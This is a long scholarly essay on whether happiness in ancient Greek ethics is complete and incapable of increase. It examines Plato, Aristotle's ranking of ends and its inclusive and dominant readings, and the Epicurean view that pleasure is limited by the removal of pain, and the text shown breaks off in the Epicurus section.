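# Happiness as complete and incapable of increase in ancient ethics

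## The question the ancient schools were answering

*Eudaimonia* is the Greek word for a human life that goes well as a whole, and English translators usually translate it as "happiness". Greek philosophers from the fourth century BCE onwards treated it as the final end (*telos*) of life, the one thing that people seek for its own sake and for whose sake they seek everything else. They disagreed about what it consists in. Aristotle held that it is virtuous activity, Epicurus that it is pleasure, and the Stoics that it is a life of virtue in agreement with nature. For all three, the happy life is in some sense complete. The Epicureans and the Stoics went further, holding that once a person is fully happy, more years, possessions, or enjoyments cannot increase that happiness.

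The conclusion matters again because some philosophers, including Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, now claim that artificial minds could have welfare far above the human range. This assumes that welfare can increase beyond that of the best human life, and the Epicureans and Stoics denied that happiness could increase in this way.

### The final end and the sum of welfare

Translating eudaimonia as "happiness" is misleading because English speakers mostly use "happy" for a feeling. The ordinary Greek synonyms were "living well" and "doing well". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Ethical Theory*, the closest English use is in remarks such as "it was a happy time in my life; my work was going well", where the speaker means successful activity and need not be reporting a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* adds that to call someone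 eudaimon is to evaluate their life, not only to describe their state of mind. A contented person could therefore believe they had eudaimonia and be wrong.

Modern discussions of welfare often start with a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* summarises utilitarianism as the view that the only moral requirement is to maximise total well-being, and a total requires an amount for each life. The ancient question is more like asking what a healthy heart is than asking how much blood a heart pumps in a minute. The answer to the first is a standard that a heart can meet, while the answer to the second is a figure, which is higher for a bigger heart.

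Mitsis (1988), in *Pleasure, Happiness, and Desire*, works out this difference for Epicurus, the ancient thinker whom modern readers most easily mistake for a utilitarian. According to Mitsis, Greek moralists largely agreed that happiness must satisfy certain formal conditions, but disagreed about how the conditions relate to one another and what satisfies them. Epicurus accepted conditions of this kind, so he had to show that a person who pursues pleasure as the final good will be self-sufficient, safe from chance, and in possession of every good that human nature needs. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick understood pleasure as a uniform inner feeling that people can observe in themselves and try to maximise. To a hedonist of Sidgwick's type, the Greek conditions look arbitrary, because a few years of intense enjoyment may contain enough of the feeling to be worth the risk of a life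 that is incomplete or dependent on others.

The contrast has at least one exception. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of Greek hedonists, said that happiness is not the final end, because people want it for the sake of the particular pleasures in it. Belief in a final end also doesn't settle whether happiness comes in amounts, since Epicurus believed in one and still spoke of the magnitude of pleasures. But the Greek framework made it natural to ask whether a life could be complete, in the sense of having everything it needs, which a philosopher who only adds up enjoyments has no particular reason to ask.

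### The surviving texts

Aristotle (384–322 BCE) studied under Plato in Athens and later founded his own school there. He was the first to write treatises on ethics, and two of them survive, the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics*. They share three books and cover much the same ground; most scholars think the *Nicomachean* is the later and better version. A third treatise, the *Magna Moralia*, may not be his. Readers can check any claim about Aristotle's view of happiness against long stretches of his own argument, so the difficulties are mostly ones of interpretation.

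Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught in Athens a generation later and held that the highest pleasure is freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance. He wrote some 300 papyrus rolls, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Epicurus (341–270 BCE)*, but very little survives. Diogenes Laertius, who compiled lives of the philosophers in the third century CE, copied three of Epicurus's letters into his last book, and the *Letter to Menoeceus* is the one on ethics. He also copied the *Principal Doctrines*, a set of forty short sayings. Other surviving sources are a second collection of sayings, the *Vatican Sayings*, and damaged papyri from a villa at Herculaneum.

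These texts are brief, so scholars who want a connected account of Epicurean pleasure turn to Cicero, the Roman statesman and writer of the first century BCE. His *On Moral Ends* contains a long debate with an Epicurean spokesman. Arenson (2009), in *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, cautions that Cicero is the most complete source but perhaps not the fairest, because he presents the debate as a contest between virtue and pleasure and wants virtue to win.

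The evidence for the early Stoics is worse, since no complete work by any of the first three heads of the school survives. Zeno of Citium founded the school around 300 BCE in a painted porch (*stoa*) in the Athenian marketplace. Cleanthes succeeded him, followed by Chrysippus, who led the school from about 230 to 206 BCE and systematized its doctrines. Chrysippus reportedly wrote 705 books, according to Antigone's *What Was Stoicism?* (2026), or more than 150 works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*; the larger number is probably a count of papyrus rolls. The Stoics identified the end with eudaimonia and defined it as "living in agreement with nature", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* translates it.

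The early Stoics' writings survive only in quotation and summary. Diogenes Laertius wrote a long account of the Stoics in his seventh book. Stobaeus, an anthologist of late antiquity, copied out an older handbook of their ethics. Cicero explained their views in Latin, with some sympathy for their moral tone and a good deal of criticism. Plutarch, a Platonist of the first and second centuries CE, wrote whole tracts against them, including one on how Stoics contradict themselves. As an opponent, he had a motive to choose the sentences that sounded most absurd, but he attacked Chrysippus by quoting him and so preserved some of his wording. Complete books by later Stoics such as Seneca, Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius survive, but they wrote in the Roman Empire, some three centuries or more after Zeno, and had their own concerns.

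### Plato on the complete good and the full jar

The demand that the good be complete is older than all three schools. It appears in Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue about whether pleasure or intelligence is the good. Socrates first gets Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, to agree that the good, whatever it turns out to be, must be perfect and sufficient, and that any creature capable of recognising it will pursue it and take no interest in things that do not include it. "Perfect" is Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation of *teleon*, an adjective related to *telos*; other translators write "complete".

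Socrates then examines a life of pleasure without any intelligence and a life of intelligence without any pleasure, on the principle that if either is the good, it will need nothing more. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would want nothing else. Socrates replies that without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. He could not remember past pleasures without memory, or expect future ones without the power to calculate, so his life would be that of an oyster. Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

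Socrates also describes a life of intelligence alone, in which someone has complete knowledge and perfect memory but feels no pleasure or pain at all. Protarchus cannot imagine anyone wanting to live like that. Everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and intelligence. Socrates infers that neither alone is the good, because if one were, adding the other would not make a life more desirable.

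The rule behind the argument in Plato's *Philebus* has mattered more than the conclusion that pleasure is not the good. If people would rather have a thing together with something else than have it alone, that thing is not the complete good. A life that passes this test must therefore be one that no further good could make more desirable. Plato returns to the point near the end of the dialogue, where Socrates reminds Protarchus that whoever has the good "always, altogether, and in all ways" needs nothing further.

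A hedonist could reply, as Protarchus does not, that memory and foresight may be worth having only because a creature that has them enjoys more, by looking back and looking forward. The oyster's life would then be poor because it contains little pleasure, and Socrates would not have shown that intelligence is good in its own right. He stipulates that the oyster has the greatest pleasures, but a hedonist can doubt whether any creature could have them without noticing. When Philebus objects that intelligence has failed the same test, Socrates replies that this may be true of his own mind but not of the divine mind. What is complete for a god may therefore differ from what is complete for a human being, and the later schools disagreed about whether it does.

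Socrates also objects to pleasure because of its structure. He sorts what exists into classes. One, which he calls the unlimited, contains everything that admits of "the more and less", such as hotter and colder. Whatever is getting hotter could get hotter still, and nothing in the idea of "hotter" marks a place to stop, whereas a definite quantity is fixed. A second class contains limits, such as equality, the double, and number generally. A third contains what results when a limit governs something unlimited, such as health, music and the seasons.

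Philebus puts pleasure among the unlimited things, saying that it would not be wholly good if it were not infinite in number and degree. Socrates answers that pain is unlimited in the same way, so the lack of a limit cannot be what makes pleasure good. He puts the combined life in the class of things that have received a limit.

If Socrates is right here, a life of pleasure alone is never complete, because a more intense pleasure is always possible. Anyone who holds that pleasure is the complete good has to find a limit in pleasure itself, and Epicurus claimed to have found one. Arenson reads his theory as a reply to the *Philebus*, but mainly on the related question of whether pleasure is the process by which an organism returns to its natural condition or the organism's healthy functioning once it is there.

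In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates argues with Callicles, an Athenian who despises conventional morality and holds that the best life is to let one's desires grow as strong as possible and have the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether people are then wrong to say that those who want nothing are happy. Callicles replies that if they were right, stones and corpses would be the happiest of all.

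Socrates answers with two stories. The first comes from a myth in which the foolish, after death, carry water in a sieve to a leaky jar. The jar stands for the part of the soul that has desires, and it leaks because nothing satisfies that part. In the second story, two men own sets of jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and thinks no more about them. The other man's jars are cracked, and he must keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Socrates asks which man is happier.

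Plato's Callicles is not persuaded. He says the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, because a pleasant life consists in the largest possible inflow. Socrates points out that a large inflow requires large holes, and compares this life to a plover's, a bird that supposedly drank and expelled water at the same time. He then asks whether a man who has an itch and can scratch it all his life is happy, and Callicles, after some protest, says yes.

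The jars prove nothing by themselves, and Socrates concedes that the myth borders on the absurd, but they separate two ways of thinking about happiness. Callicles treats happiness as a rate of flow, which has no natural limit, while Socrates treats it as something more like the level in a vessel, which can be full. Socrates' objection to Callicles is good as far as it goes, since pleasure that consists in filling needs a lack to fill, and more of the pleasure requires more of the lack. But he does not answer Callicles' own objection here. He has not said what the man with the full jars enjoys, and a state in which nothing is missing might also be one in which nothing is felt. Any philosopher who identifies the best life with the full jar has to answer this objection.

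### Three kinds of increase

The claim that happiness cannot be increased is ambiguous, because happiness might grow in three ways. It might grow in degree, becoming more intense or more perfect, as when someone comes to understand better what they already love. It might grow by addition, when a happy person gains a further good such as a friend or a fortune. Or it might grow in duration, when the same happiness lasts thirty years instead of ten. A philosopher can consistently deny one of these and accept another, for example by holding that happiness has no degrees but that a longer stretch of it is better.

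Plato's arguments in the *Philebus* bear mainly on two of the three. The comparison of lives is about addition, and the passage on "the more and less" is about degree. Plato says little there about duration except that one must have the good "always", and someone who wants happiness always might reasonably want a long life.

"Cannot be increased" is ambiguous in another way. Happiness might come in amounts and have a maximum, just as a full jar cannot be made fuller. Or it might not come in amounts at all, like the validity of a geometric proof. The two views need different arguments. If happiness has a maximum, people who fall short of it can be nearer to it or further away, and the philosopher has to explain what fixes the limit. If happiness has no amounts, there is no such distance, so the philosopher has to explain why someone who is improving but not yet happy should count as better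 off, or else deny that they are. Epicurus used the language of a maximum when he wrote of a limit to the magnitude of pleasures. The Stoic doctrine that virtue has no degrees fits the second view better.

If happiness comes in amounts and has a maximum, that maximum could still differ between kinds of beings. Two full jars can hold different quantities, so showing that a human life can be full does not show that no other kind of being could have more happiness. Socrates compares sound jars with cracked ones but never asks about their size. If happiness is instead like validity, which does not come in amounts, no happy being could have more of it than another.

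## Aristotle: a good that lacks nothing

Aristotle took over Plato's demand that the good be complete and sufficient, and he defined both terms in Book I, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1097a15–b21). He first sets out the conditions that anything must meet to count as happiness, then argues that virtuous activity meets them.

### The ranking of ends

In *From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, a selection in W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle begins with the crafts. Doctors aim at health, generals at victory and architects at a house, and in each case the good is what they do everything else for. If all human action has one end, that end will be the good people can achieve by action, and if it has several, the good will be those ends. In an earlier chapter (I.2), he argues that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because the series would be infinite and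 their desire would be empty. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, points out that this does not prove that people desire only one thing for itself, and that Aristotle need not have thought it did.

In I.7 Aristotle next ranks ends by whether people want them for something further. People choose wealth, flutes and tools in general only for the sake of something else, so these are not complete ends (*teleion*, which Ross translates as "final" and others as "complete"). They choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for themselves, since they would choose each of them even if nothing came of it. But they also choose these things for the sake of happiness, because they believe these things will make them happy. They always choose happiness for itself, and never for the sake of honour, pleasure or anything else. Aristotle calls such an end complete without qualification.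 If there are several complete ends, he says, the good will be the most complete of them.

Completeness in this sense concerns the order of a person's reasons. Someone might ask a man why he is saving money, then why he wants to travel, and so on, until he answers that this is what he takes living well to be, after which there is nothing further to ask. Happiness could be complete in this way without having an upper limit. A miser who no longer thinks of money as something to spend, for example, treats it as an end that serves nothing further, but he always wants more. If Aristotle has an argument for a limit, it must come from his other condition, self-sufficiency.

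### Self-sufficiency and "without being counted"

Aristotle uses "self-sufficient" to mean enough for someone with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not just for a person living alone, because human beings are by nature members of a community. He adds that this list needs a limit, since it would never end if it extended to ancestors, descendants and friends of friends, but he leaves the question of where to set it for later. He then defines the self-sufficient as "that which when isolated makes life desirable and lacking in nothing". The words "when isolated" recall the test in Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates considers pleasure and intelligence each by itself.

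The claim that happiness lacks nothing depends on what "lacking" means. To lack something can mean simply not to have it, or to be without something needed. A dinner can lack nothing in the second sense although there is plenty of other food in the city. Gasser-Wingate, in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation*, says that the condition that happiness lacks nothing at first suggests a very comprehensive good, one that includes anything whose absence would leave a life short in some respect. But he thinks that Aristotle plainly did not want happiness to include every possible pleasure or honour, or the largest possible amount of them, and he credits Stephen White with bringing this out.

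Most of the dispute is about the next sentence in I.7. Aristotle says that happiness is the most desirable of all things "without being counted as one good thing among others". If people counted it this way, he continues, adding even the least of goods would make it more desirable, because the result would be a larger sum of goods, and the larger sum is always more desirable.

It helps to separate three claims that are hard to hold together:

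- Happiness is the most choiceworthy of all things.
- Any good is more choiceworthy together with a further good than by itself.
- Some good lies outside happiness, so that a happy person could gain it.

According to the claim about further goods, happiness together with the outside good is more choiceworthy than happiness alone. But then happiness is not the most choiceworthy of all things. Readers of Aristotle therefore have to give up or restrict one of the three claims.

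On the inclusive reading, happiness already contains all the other goods worth having for themselves, so listing it beside them counts them twice, like listing a bill's total as one of its items. Happiness cannot improve because there is nothing left to add. This argument works only if happiness does contain everything of value, since adding a missing good could still improve it.

On the other reading, happiness does not contain the other goods, but it does not belong on a list with them either. A doctor who ranks treatments does not rank health among them, because health is what makes them worth giving. I.12 gives this reading some support. Aristotle says there that people praise good things by reference to something else, but prize happiness, which is the first principle and cause of goods. On this reading, the idea that a small addition could improve happiness depends on wrongly treating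 it as one more ordinary good.

Some readers who keep happiness separate from other goods think Aristotle is comparing single goods with single goods. On their reading, happiness is better than health, friendship or honour taken one at a time, but happiness with a friend is still better than happiness without one. Aristotle would then be conceding that happiness can be improved. The grammar allows this, because Aristotle uses a bare participle ("counted together, it is clearly more choiceworthy") and Ross supplies the "if it were". Still, it would be an odd concession in an argument that happiness lacks nothing, and it is hard to reconcile with what Aristotle says about pleasure in the last book.

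### The argument from addition

In Book X, chapter 2 (1172b23–34), Aristotle discusses Eudoxus, an astronomer and mathematician associated with Plato's Academy, who held that pleasure is the good. One of his reasons was that adding pleasure to any other good, such as a just action, makes that good more choiceworthy. Aristotle replies that this shows only that pleasure is one good among others, because every good is more choiceworthy with another good than alone. He then remarks that Plato used the same kind of argument against pleasure when he compared the pleasant life with and without wisdom. If the combination is better, pleasure is not the good, since nothing added to the good can make it more choiceworthy. Aristotle concludes that nothing else can be the good either if adding something good in itself improves it. He says he is looking for a good that passes this test and that human beings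 can share in.

Suppose a woman spends her evenings listening to music with great delight but no understanding of it. If the same delight together with an understanding of how the music works would be more worth choosing, then a life of delight alone is not complete. This holds however small the improvement is. If delight were worth 100 and understanding only 1, the two together would be worth 101, and delight alone would still not be complete. The argument therefore shows that pleasure is not the whole of what people have reason to want. It doesn't show that pleasure is a minor good, or that any other single good is greater. A hedonist can resist the argument only by denying that the evenings with understanding are better when the delight is exactly the same.

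Understanding without delight fails the same test, and so does honour. Applying the test to happiness itself raises a problem. Suppose a woman is happy by Aristotle's standards. She acts well, has friends and enough money, and eats a fig that she enjoys. If the fig makes her life better, then happiness without the fig was not the good. If it doesn't because happiness already included the fig, then happiness includes every small pleasure anyone could have, and nobody has ever been happy. The remaining possibility is that the fig is pleasant but doesn't make her life more choiceworthy. Aristotle would then have to explain why, since he lists pleasure among the things people choose for their own sake.

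Aristotle gives part of an explanation in I.8, where he says that the life of virtuous people has its pleasure in itself and does not need it as an added charm. He adds that a person who did not enjoy just actions would not be just. So the happy life already contains pleasure, and the fig adds only a little more of the same kind of good. Schwartz (2016), in *The Limits of Eudaimonia in the Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that this pleasure does not follow from Aristotle's definition of happiness, since a flautist can play excellently and hate playing. Even if one grants Aristotle the pleasure, the distinction between kinds and amounts of good does not fit easily with I.7, where he speaks of adding "even the least of goods" and not only a good of a new kind. He does not say that he means kinds, as defenders of a strict limit need him to.

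### Inclusive and dominant ends

Modern scholars mostly discuss these passages in terms that Hardie introduced. He distinguishes two ideas of a single end of life. A person with an inclusive end sees that some of his desires matter more than others and that some conflict, and plans to achieve the most important as fully as possible. Happiness in this sense is the harmonious satisfaction of desires. A person with a dominant end organises his life around one supreme object, such as money, fame or science. Hardie thinks this is rare, and gives Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as possible examples.

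Hardie complains that Aristotle confused an inclusive end with a dominant one. He takes the "without being counted" sentence, along with the remark in I.2 that the end of politics embraces other ends, as evidence that Aristotle was moving toward the inclusive idea. Hardie thinks these considerations should have led Aristotle to define happiness as the full and harmonious achievement of a person's primary ends. But Aristotle's explicit view, according to Hardie, is that the supreme end is the object of one prime desire, namely philosophy. Hardie's paper is better described as a criticism of Aristotle for not holding the inclusive view consistently, though later writers sometimes list it among the defences of the inclusive reading. Hardie thinks the best life cannot consist in gaining one object and losing all the others, even if that object is philosophy.

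If Hardie's inclusive end is a plan, happiness may have a limit without containing every good. A person's time is limited, and another evening with friends may take the place of an evening's work. Once the plan is as good as it can be, an addition in one place means a loss somewhere else, so the fig would be an improvement only if it displaced nothing. But this limit depends on the person's circumstances and powers, and would be higher for someone who needed less sleep. Aristotle's claim in I.7 seems to be about what happiness is, not about how much a particular person can fit in.

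Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, argues that Aristotle held an inclusive view of happiness. He mainly tries to explain how people can choose honour or virtue both for itself and for the sake of happiness. If happiness were a result that virtue produces, virtue would look like a means to it. He argues that happiness is made up of activities that are ends in themselves, so doing something for the sake of happiness can mean doing it as a part of the whole. A violinist plays the slow movement of a sonata because it is worth playing, and also for the sake of the sonata it belongs to. On this view happiness is the most complete end because it includes all the complete ends. Nobody seeks it for the sake of anything else because no worthwhile end lies outside it.

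The main evidence against Ackrill is Aristotle's definition of happiness. Aristotle reasons that the good of a flute-player lies in his function, playing the flute, so the good of a human being must lie in the human function. Humans share life with plants and perception with animals, so their function must be activity of the rational part of the soul. The human good is therefore activity of soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, "in accordance with the best and most complete", which sounds like a single virtue. Hardie thinks this virtue must be theoretical wisdom, although Aristotle does not make this clear in Book I. Ackrill replies that the argument supports only a conclusion about all the virtues together, and that Aristotle argues this way in the parallel passage of the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he contrasts complete virtue with the single virtues that are its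 parts. Aristotle also speaks of "complete virtue" later in Book I without seeming to mean wisdom in particular.

Book X is harder for Ackrill, because Aristotle says there that contemplation is perfect happiness and that the life of justice and courage is happy in a secondary way. In a passage that Reece quotes in *Aristotle on Happiness, Virtue, and Wisdom*, Ackrill acknowledges that most of the *Ethics* makes good action at least a major element of the best life, and that Aristotle does not explain how to combine this with what he says about contemplation in Book X.

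Ackrill's reading may also give less support than it first seems to for the claim that happiness cannot grow. He treats happiness as a whole made up of activities, and Schwartz observes that his account still limits these to virtuous activities of some kind. Personal beauty and good birth, which Aristotle treats as contributing to a happy life, are not activities, so they would fall outside the whole, and a happy person could still gain goods of that sort. Happiness would have to include everything good in itself to rule out all improvement by addition, and Ackrill's evidence best supports a much weaker view.

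Richard Kraut and Robert Heinaman are the most prominent opponents of the inclusive reading. Gasser-Wingate cites Heinaman's *Eudaimonia and Self-sufficiency in the Nicomachean Ethics* (1988), among other works, against the inference from self-sufficiency to a comprehensive happiness. As Gasser-Wingate explains this position, happiness may be a single good, virtuous activity, which makes a life lack nothing of significance because nothing is more choiceworthy than a life of virtue. Friends, health and some money are still necessary, because nobody can be generous with nothing to give. But they are conditions of happiness, not parts of it, just as an orchestra needs a hall that is no part of the symphony. Gasser-Wingate finds Kraut's argument on this point convincing. The self-sufficiency condition fits a single good as well as a combination, so it cannot decide between them.

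This seems right about the definition of self-sufficiency, but it leaves a problem about the argument from addition. There Aristotle asks whether adding any good in itself, significant or not, would make a life more choiceworthy. In I.6 his examples of such goods are sight, intelligence and certain pleasures and honours. If virtuous activity with better sight is more choiceworthy than virtuous activity alone, then virtuous activity is not the good, by the same reasoning Aristotle uses to rule out pleasure. A defender of the single-good reading has to say either that such things are valuable to a happy person only for what they contribute to his activity, or that the test is less strict than it sounds.

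Gasser-Wingate proposes that a self-sufficient activity, for Aristotle, is one whose success depends on the agent and not on luck or outside help. In I.7 Aristotle says that by "self-sufficient" he does not mean sufficient for a solitary person. Yet in X.7 he calls contemplation the most self-sufficient activity because a just person needs other people to treat justly, while a philosopher can think alone, and does so better the wiser he is. Some scholars conclude that he uses the word in two senses. Gasser-Wingate prefers a single sense because Aristotle says that the argument of X.7 agrees with what he said before, by which he almost certainly means I.7.

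On Gasser-Wingate's reading, self-sufficiency comes in degrees, although in I.7 a good seems simply to have it or not. He compares the word "tall", which applies to anyone with enough height, even if someone else could be taller. Human happiness would likewise count as self-sufficient because it is highly so, or as self-sufficient as a human activity can be. If he is right, "lacking in nothing" describes a standard that a life can meet and also exceed, rather than a maximum.

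In *Ethics with Aristotle*, Broadie (1991) suggests that the texts conflict because Aristotle moves between thinking of the supreme good as a certain sort of life and thinking of it as the element within a life that would make it happy. This distinction resolves some of the conflict. A life can contain friends, figs and music, while virtuous activity is what makes it a happy one. But the question about improvement then has to be asked of both the element and the life. Perhaps nothing can replace or outrank the element, yet one life that contains it may still be better than another that does.

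### "More blessed"

Aristotle says almost exactly this in I.10, and it is the main difficulty for anyone who credits him with an upper limit. The chapter discusses the Athenian statesman Solon's saying that we should call nobody happy until he is dead. Aristotle replies that if people followed every turn of a man's fortunes, they would call him happy, then wretched, then happy again, making him out to be a chameleon. He holds that virtuous activity determines whether someone is happy, and that it is the most lasting thing in human life. Human life also needs good fortune, but living well does not consist in it.

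Aristotle then considers how much fortune matters (1100b22–30). Small pieces of good or bad luck do not tip the balance of a life. Many great successes, however, make a life *makarioteron*, "more blessed", because they add beauty to it and the person can use them in a fine and excellent way. Ross translates *makarioteron* as "happier", while Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, keeps "more blessed". Great misfortunes crush and spoil blessedness, because they bring pain and hinder many activities.

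The remark about small pieces of luck fits the fig quite well, since a fig would not tip the balance. It fits I.7 less well, because there even the least of goods would improve anything in the list. And if a run of great successes improves the life of someone who is already happy, then his happiness could be increased, unless being more blessed is different from being happier.

Some scholars think that "blessed" means something different from "happy." Schwartz reports that the commentators Ross and H. H. Joachim took "blessed" to mean virtuous activity together with good fortune. In I.10, Aristotle says that a happy man can never become miserable, because he will never do hateful or mean acts, but that he will not reach blessedness if he meets with fortunes like those of Priam, the king of Troy who lost his sons and his city in old age. This seems to fit their view exactly, since one could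 read it as saying that Priam was happy but not blessed.

Brown bases the distinction between happiness and blessedness on the order of Aristotle's reasons in I.8. Aristotle says there that happiness needs external goods, because fine actions are impossible or not easy without them. They are not easy, he explains, because some goods, such as friends and wealth, serve as tools, and lacking others, such as good birth, good children and beauty, spoils blessedness. If blessedness were the same as happiness, Aristotle would not need the step about fine actions. He could have argued directly that happiness needs beauty because ugliness spoils it.

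Brown concludes that happiness in Aristotle's own sense is only virtuous activity, while blessedness is the ordinary idea of a life that has, as far as possible, everything one might wish for. He connects this with Aristotle's distinction between wish and choice in Book III. People can wish for things they cannot bring about, such as immortality or a particular athlete's victory, but they can choose only what they think is in their power. On his reading, happiness is the aim that guides choice, and blessedness covers everything one wishes for. A man whose children turn out well has a more blessed life, but his aim in acting does not change.

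This saves the claim that good fortune is no part of happiness, but it may not save the claim that happiness is complete. If a happy and fortunate life is better than a happy life, then happiness with good fortune is more choiceworthy than happiness alone, and by the argument from addition happiness is not the good. Brown's distinction suggests the reply that the test concerns what is worth choosing, and nobody can choose to be lucky. I doubt that Aristotle could rely on this, because in X.2 he asks which of the whole lives he compares is better, and one can prefer one life to another without being able to bring either about.

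The texts also make it hard to separate happiness from blessedness. In I.7 Aristotle says that one day does not make a man "blessed and happy", as if the two words went together, and he applies the same pair to the gods. In I.10, right after the sentence about Priam, he says that many great misfortunes can remove a man from his happy state, and that the man would need a long time and many splendid successes to recover his happiness. So Priam does seem to lose happiness and not only blessedness. Hirji (2020), in *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, leaves the relation between the two words open but mentions that blessedness may be an especially exalted form of happiness. In that case happiness has at least two levels, and someone on the lower one can rise.

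Brown allows for another reading of I.10, on which good fortune improves a happy life only through virtuous activity. Wealth provides tools for this activity, standing in the community provides occasions for it, and the fulfilment of wishes removes pain that would spoil it. This reading keeps fortune out of the definition of happiness, but if happiness is virtuous activity and fortune allows more or finer activity, then fortune increases happiness. Aristotle says in X.8 that deeds need many things, and need more "the greater and nobler the deeds are". A person who moves from small acts of generosity to great ones would be exercising the same virtue on a larger scale, and the definition does not specify a point at which scale stops mattering.

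Hirji bases her interpretation on *Politics* VII.13, where Aristotle says that happiness is the complete exercise of virtue, and that this exercise must be unqualified. A judge who imposes a just punishment acts from virtue, but it would be better if nobody needed punishing. Someone who confers honours or creates prosperity aims at something good without qualification. An excellent man would make noble use of poverty or disease, but blessedness lies in the opposite conditions. Hirji infers that the external goods a happy person needs are those that allow him to aim at unqualified goods. She says this could help supporters of the inclusive reading by setting a principled limit to how much is enough.

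On Hirji's account, good fortune can bring a virtuous person from an incomplete exercise of virtue to a complete one, and after that more fortune would not make it more complete. This is the best case for reading I.10 as consistent with a limit on happiness. But it explains the harm of misfortune better than the benefit of great success. When Aristotle says that great successes make a life "more blessed", he seems to be describing a life that is already going well, and one of his two reasons is that the successes add beauty to it.

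### How far Aristotle's happiness is bounded

Aristotle comes closest to a strict limit on adding to happiness in I.7 and X.2, where he requires that the good be something no further good can improve. But he is unwilling to say that great good fortune makes no difference. Scholars have offered several ways to reconcile the two. On the strongest inclusive reading, happiness contains everything that is good in itself, a standard hardly any human life could meet. On Brown's reading, happiness stays fixed but a happy life can get better. I think the evidence favours a weaker requirement than the wording of X.2 suggests, namely that a happy life already has what matters most in a human life. Its owner then has no reason to give it up for any other good, though further goods can still improve it somewhat.

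Aristotle allows happiness to vary in degree. In X.7 and X.8 he describes the life of contemplation as the happiest, and the life of the other virtues as happy "in a secondary degree". He holds that beings are happy only to the extent that they can contemplate, and calls those with a larger share of contemplation "more truly happy". The pleasure proper to contemplation increases the activity, and a wiser philosopher contemplates better than a less wise one. So one happy person can be happier than another, and a person can become happier by becoming wiser. Aristotle extends the scale beyond human beings, saying that the activity of God surpasses all others in blessedness. He also requires "a complete life" for happiness. Just as one swallow does not make a summer, a very short period of virtuous activity is not enough.

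The limit Aristotle defends most consistently is on the ends people pursue, not on how much happiness they can have. No one could want happiness for the sake of something beyond it, and more possessions do not make it more of an end. A person can still have it more or less fully. Little in Aristotle rules out a being far happier than any human, provided that its advantage lay in better activity and not merely in having more.

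## Epicurus: pleasure reaches its limit when pain is gone

Aristotle thought great good fortune could improve a happy life, whereas Epicurus held that happiness, which he identified with pleasure, reaches a maximum. Plato's *Philebus* treats pleasure as having no limit, so Epicurus had to argue that it has one, and he claimed that ordinary people can reach it. "The magnitude of pleasures is limited by the removal of all pain," he writes in *Principal Doctrines* 3. Someone with no bodily pain or mental distress therefore already has as much pleasure as anyone can have, rather than being in a neutral state between pleasure and pain.

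### What "varied but not increased" means

In *Principal Doctrines* 18, Epicurus writes that once the pain of want has gone, pleasure "in the flesh" no longer increases but only varies. The Greek verb, *poikillein*, can also mean to embroider or to make many-coloured, and one translator writes "embellished". Suppose a woman's hunger hurts, and she eats barley bread until it has gone. She then eats a honey cake and enjoys it. For Epicurus, the cake makes her pleasure different but no greater, because the bread has left no hunger for it to remove, though most people would say that the cake made her evening more pleasant.

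The saying about variation concerns the pain of want, while the saying about magnitude concerns all pain. If the woman also has a toothache, the bread ends her hunger, but her bodily pleasure as a whole stays short of its limit because her tooth still hurts. The pleasure of the mind has its own limit, which the bread does not affect.

In the *Letter to Menoeceus* (128–131), Epicurus applies the idea to a whole life. The end of life, he says, is health of body and peace of mind, and a creature that has both need not look for anything it lacks. People feel the need for pleasure only when its absence pains them. He denies that he means the pleasures of prodigals, and says that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who needs them. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, explains that Epicurus means cheap food can bring a person to the same limit of pleasure as expensive food,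 not that a hungrier person gets more pleasure from the bread.

### Why pleasure cannot grow beyond painlessness

The fullest argument comes from Torquatus, the Epicurean spokesman in Cicero's *De Finibus* (*On Moral Ends*). Opponents described freedom from pain as an intermediate state, neither pleasant nor painful. Torquatus replies that Epicurus recognised no such state, and that what they call intermediate is in fact the highest pleasure. His reasoning at I.37–39 comes to this:

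1. Anyone who is aware of their own condition is in either pleasure or pain.
2. Someone who is aware and has no pain is therefore in pleasure.
3. Pleasure grows only as pain shrinks.
4. When no pain is left, pleasure has no way to grow.

The first step requires awareness, which answers Callicles's remark about happy stones and corpses. They have no pain, but unlike the woman who has eaten her bread, they cannot notice how they are. Wolfsdorf, in *Epicurus on the Telos of the Mind*, finds the same requirement in the *Letter to Menoeceus*, where Epicurus says that everything good and bad lies in consciousness.

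Torquatus illustrates the second step with a statue in Athens of the Stoic Chrysippus, who sits with one hand held out. The gesture recalls Chrysippus's argument that your hand, as it is now, wants nothing, but would want pleasure if pleasure were the good, so pleasure is not the good. Torquatus thinks this works against the Cyrenaics, for whom pleasure is a stirring of the senses, because a hand at rest has no such stirring. It fails against Epicurus, because a hand without pain already has the highest pleasure and so has no reason to want it.

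Torquatus wants to show that painlessness is the greatest pleasure, but the lack of a middle state between pleasure and pain would show only that it is a pleasure. A blog post on the passage, *Cicero De Finibus 1.37–8* (2009), raises the difficulty that if Torquatus merely means that a conscious being is always in pleasure or in pain, it is unclear why that should support his claim about the highest pleasure. Pleasure could still vary in degree, just as an open door can open wider even though every door is either open or shut.

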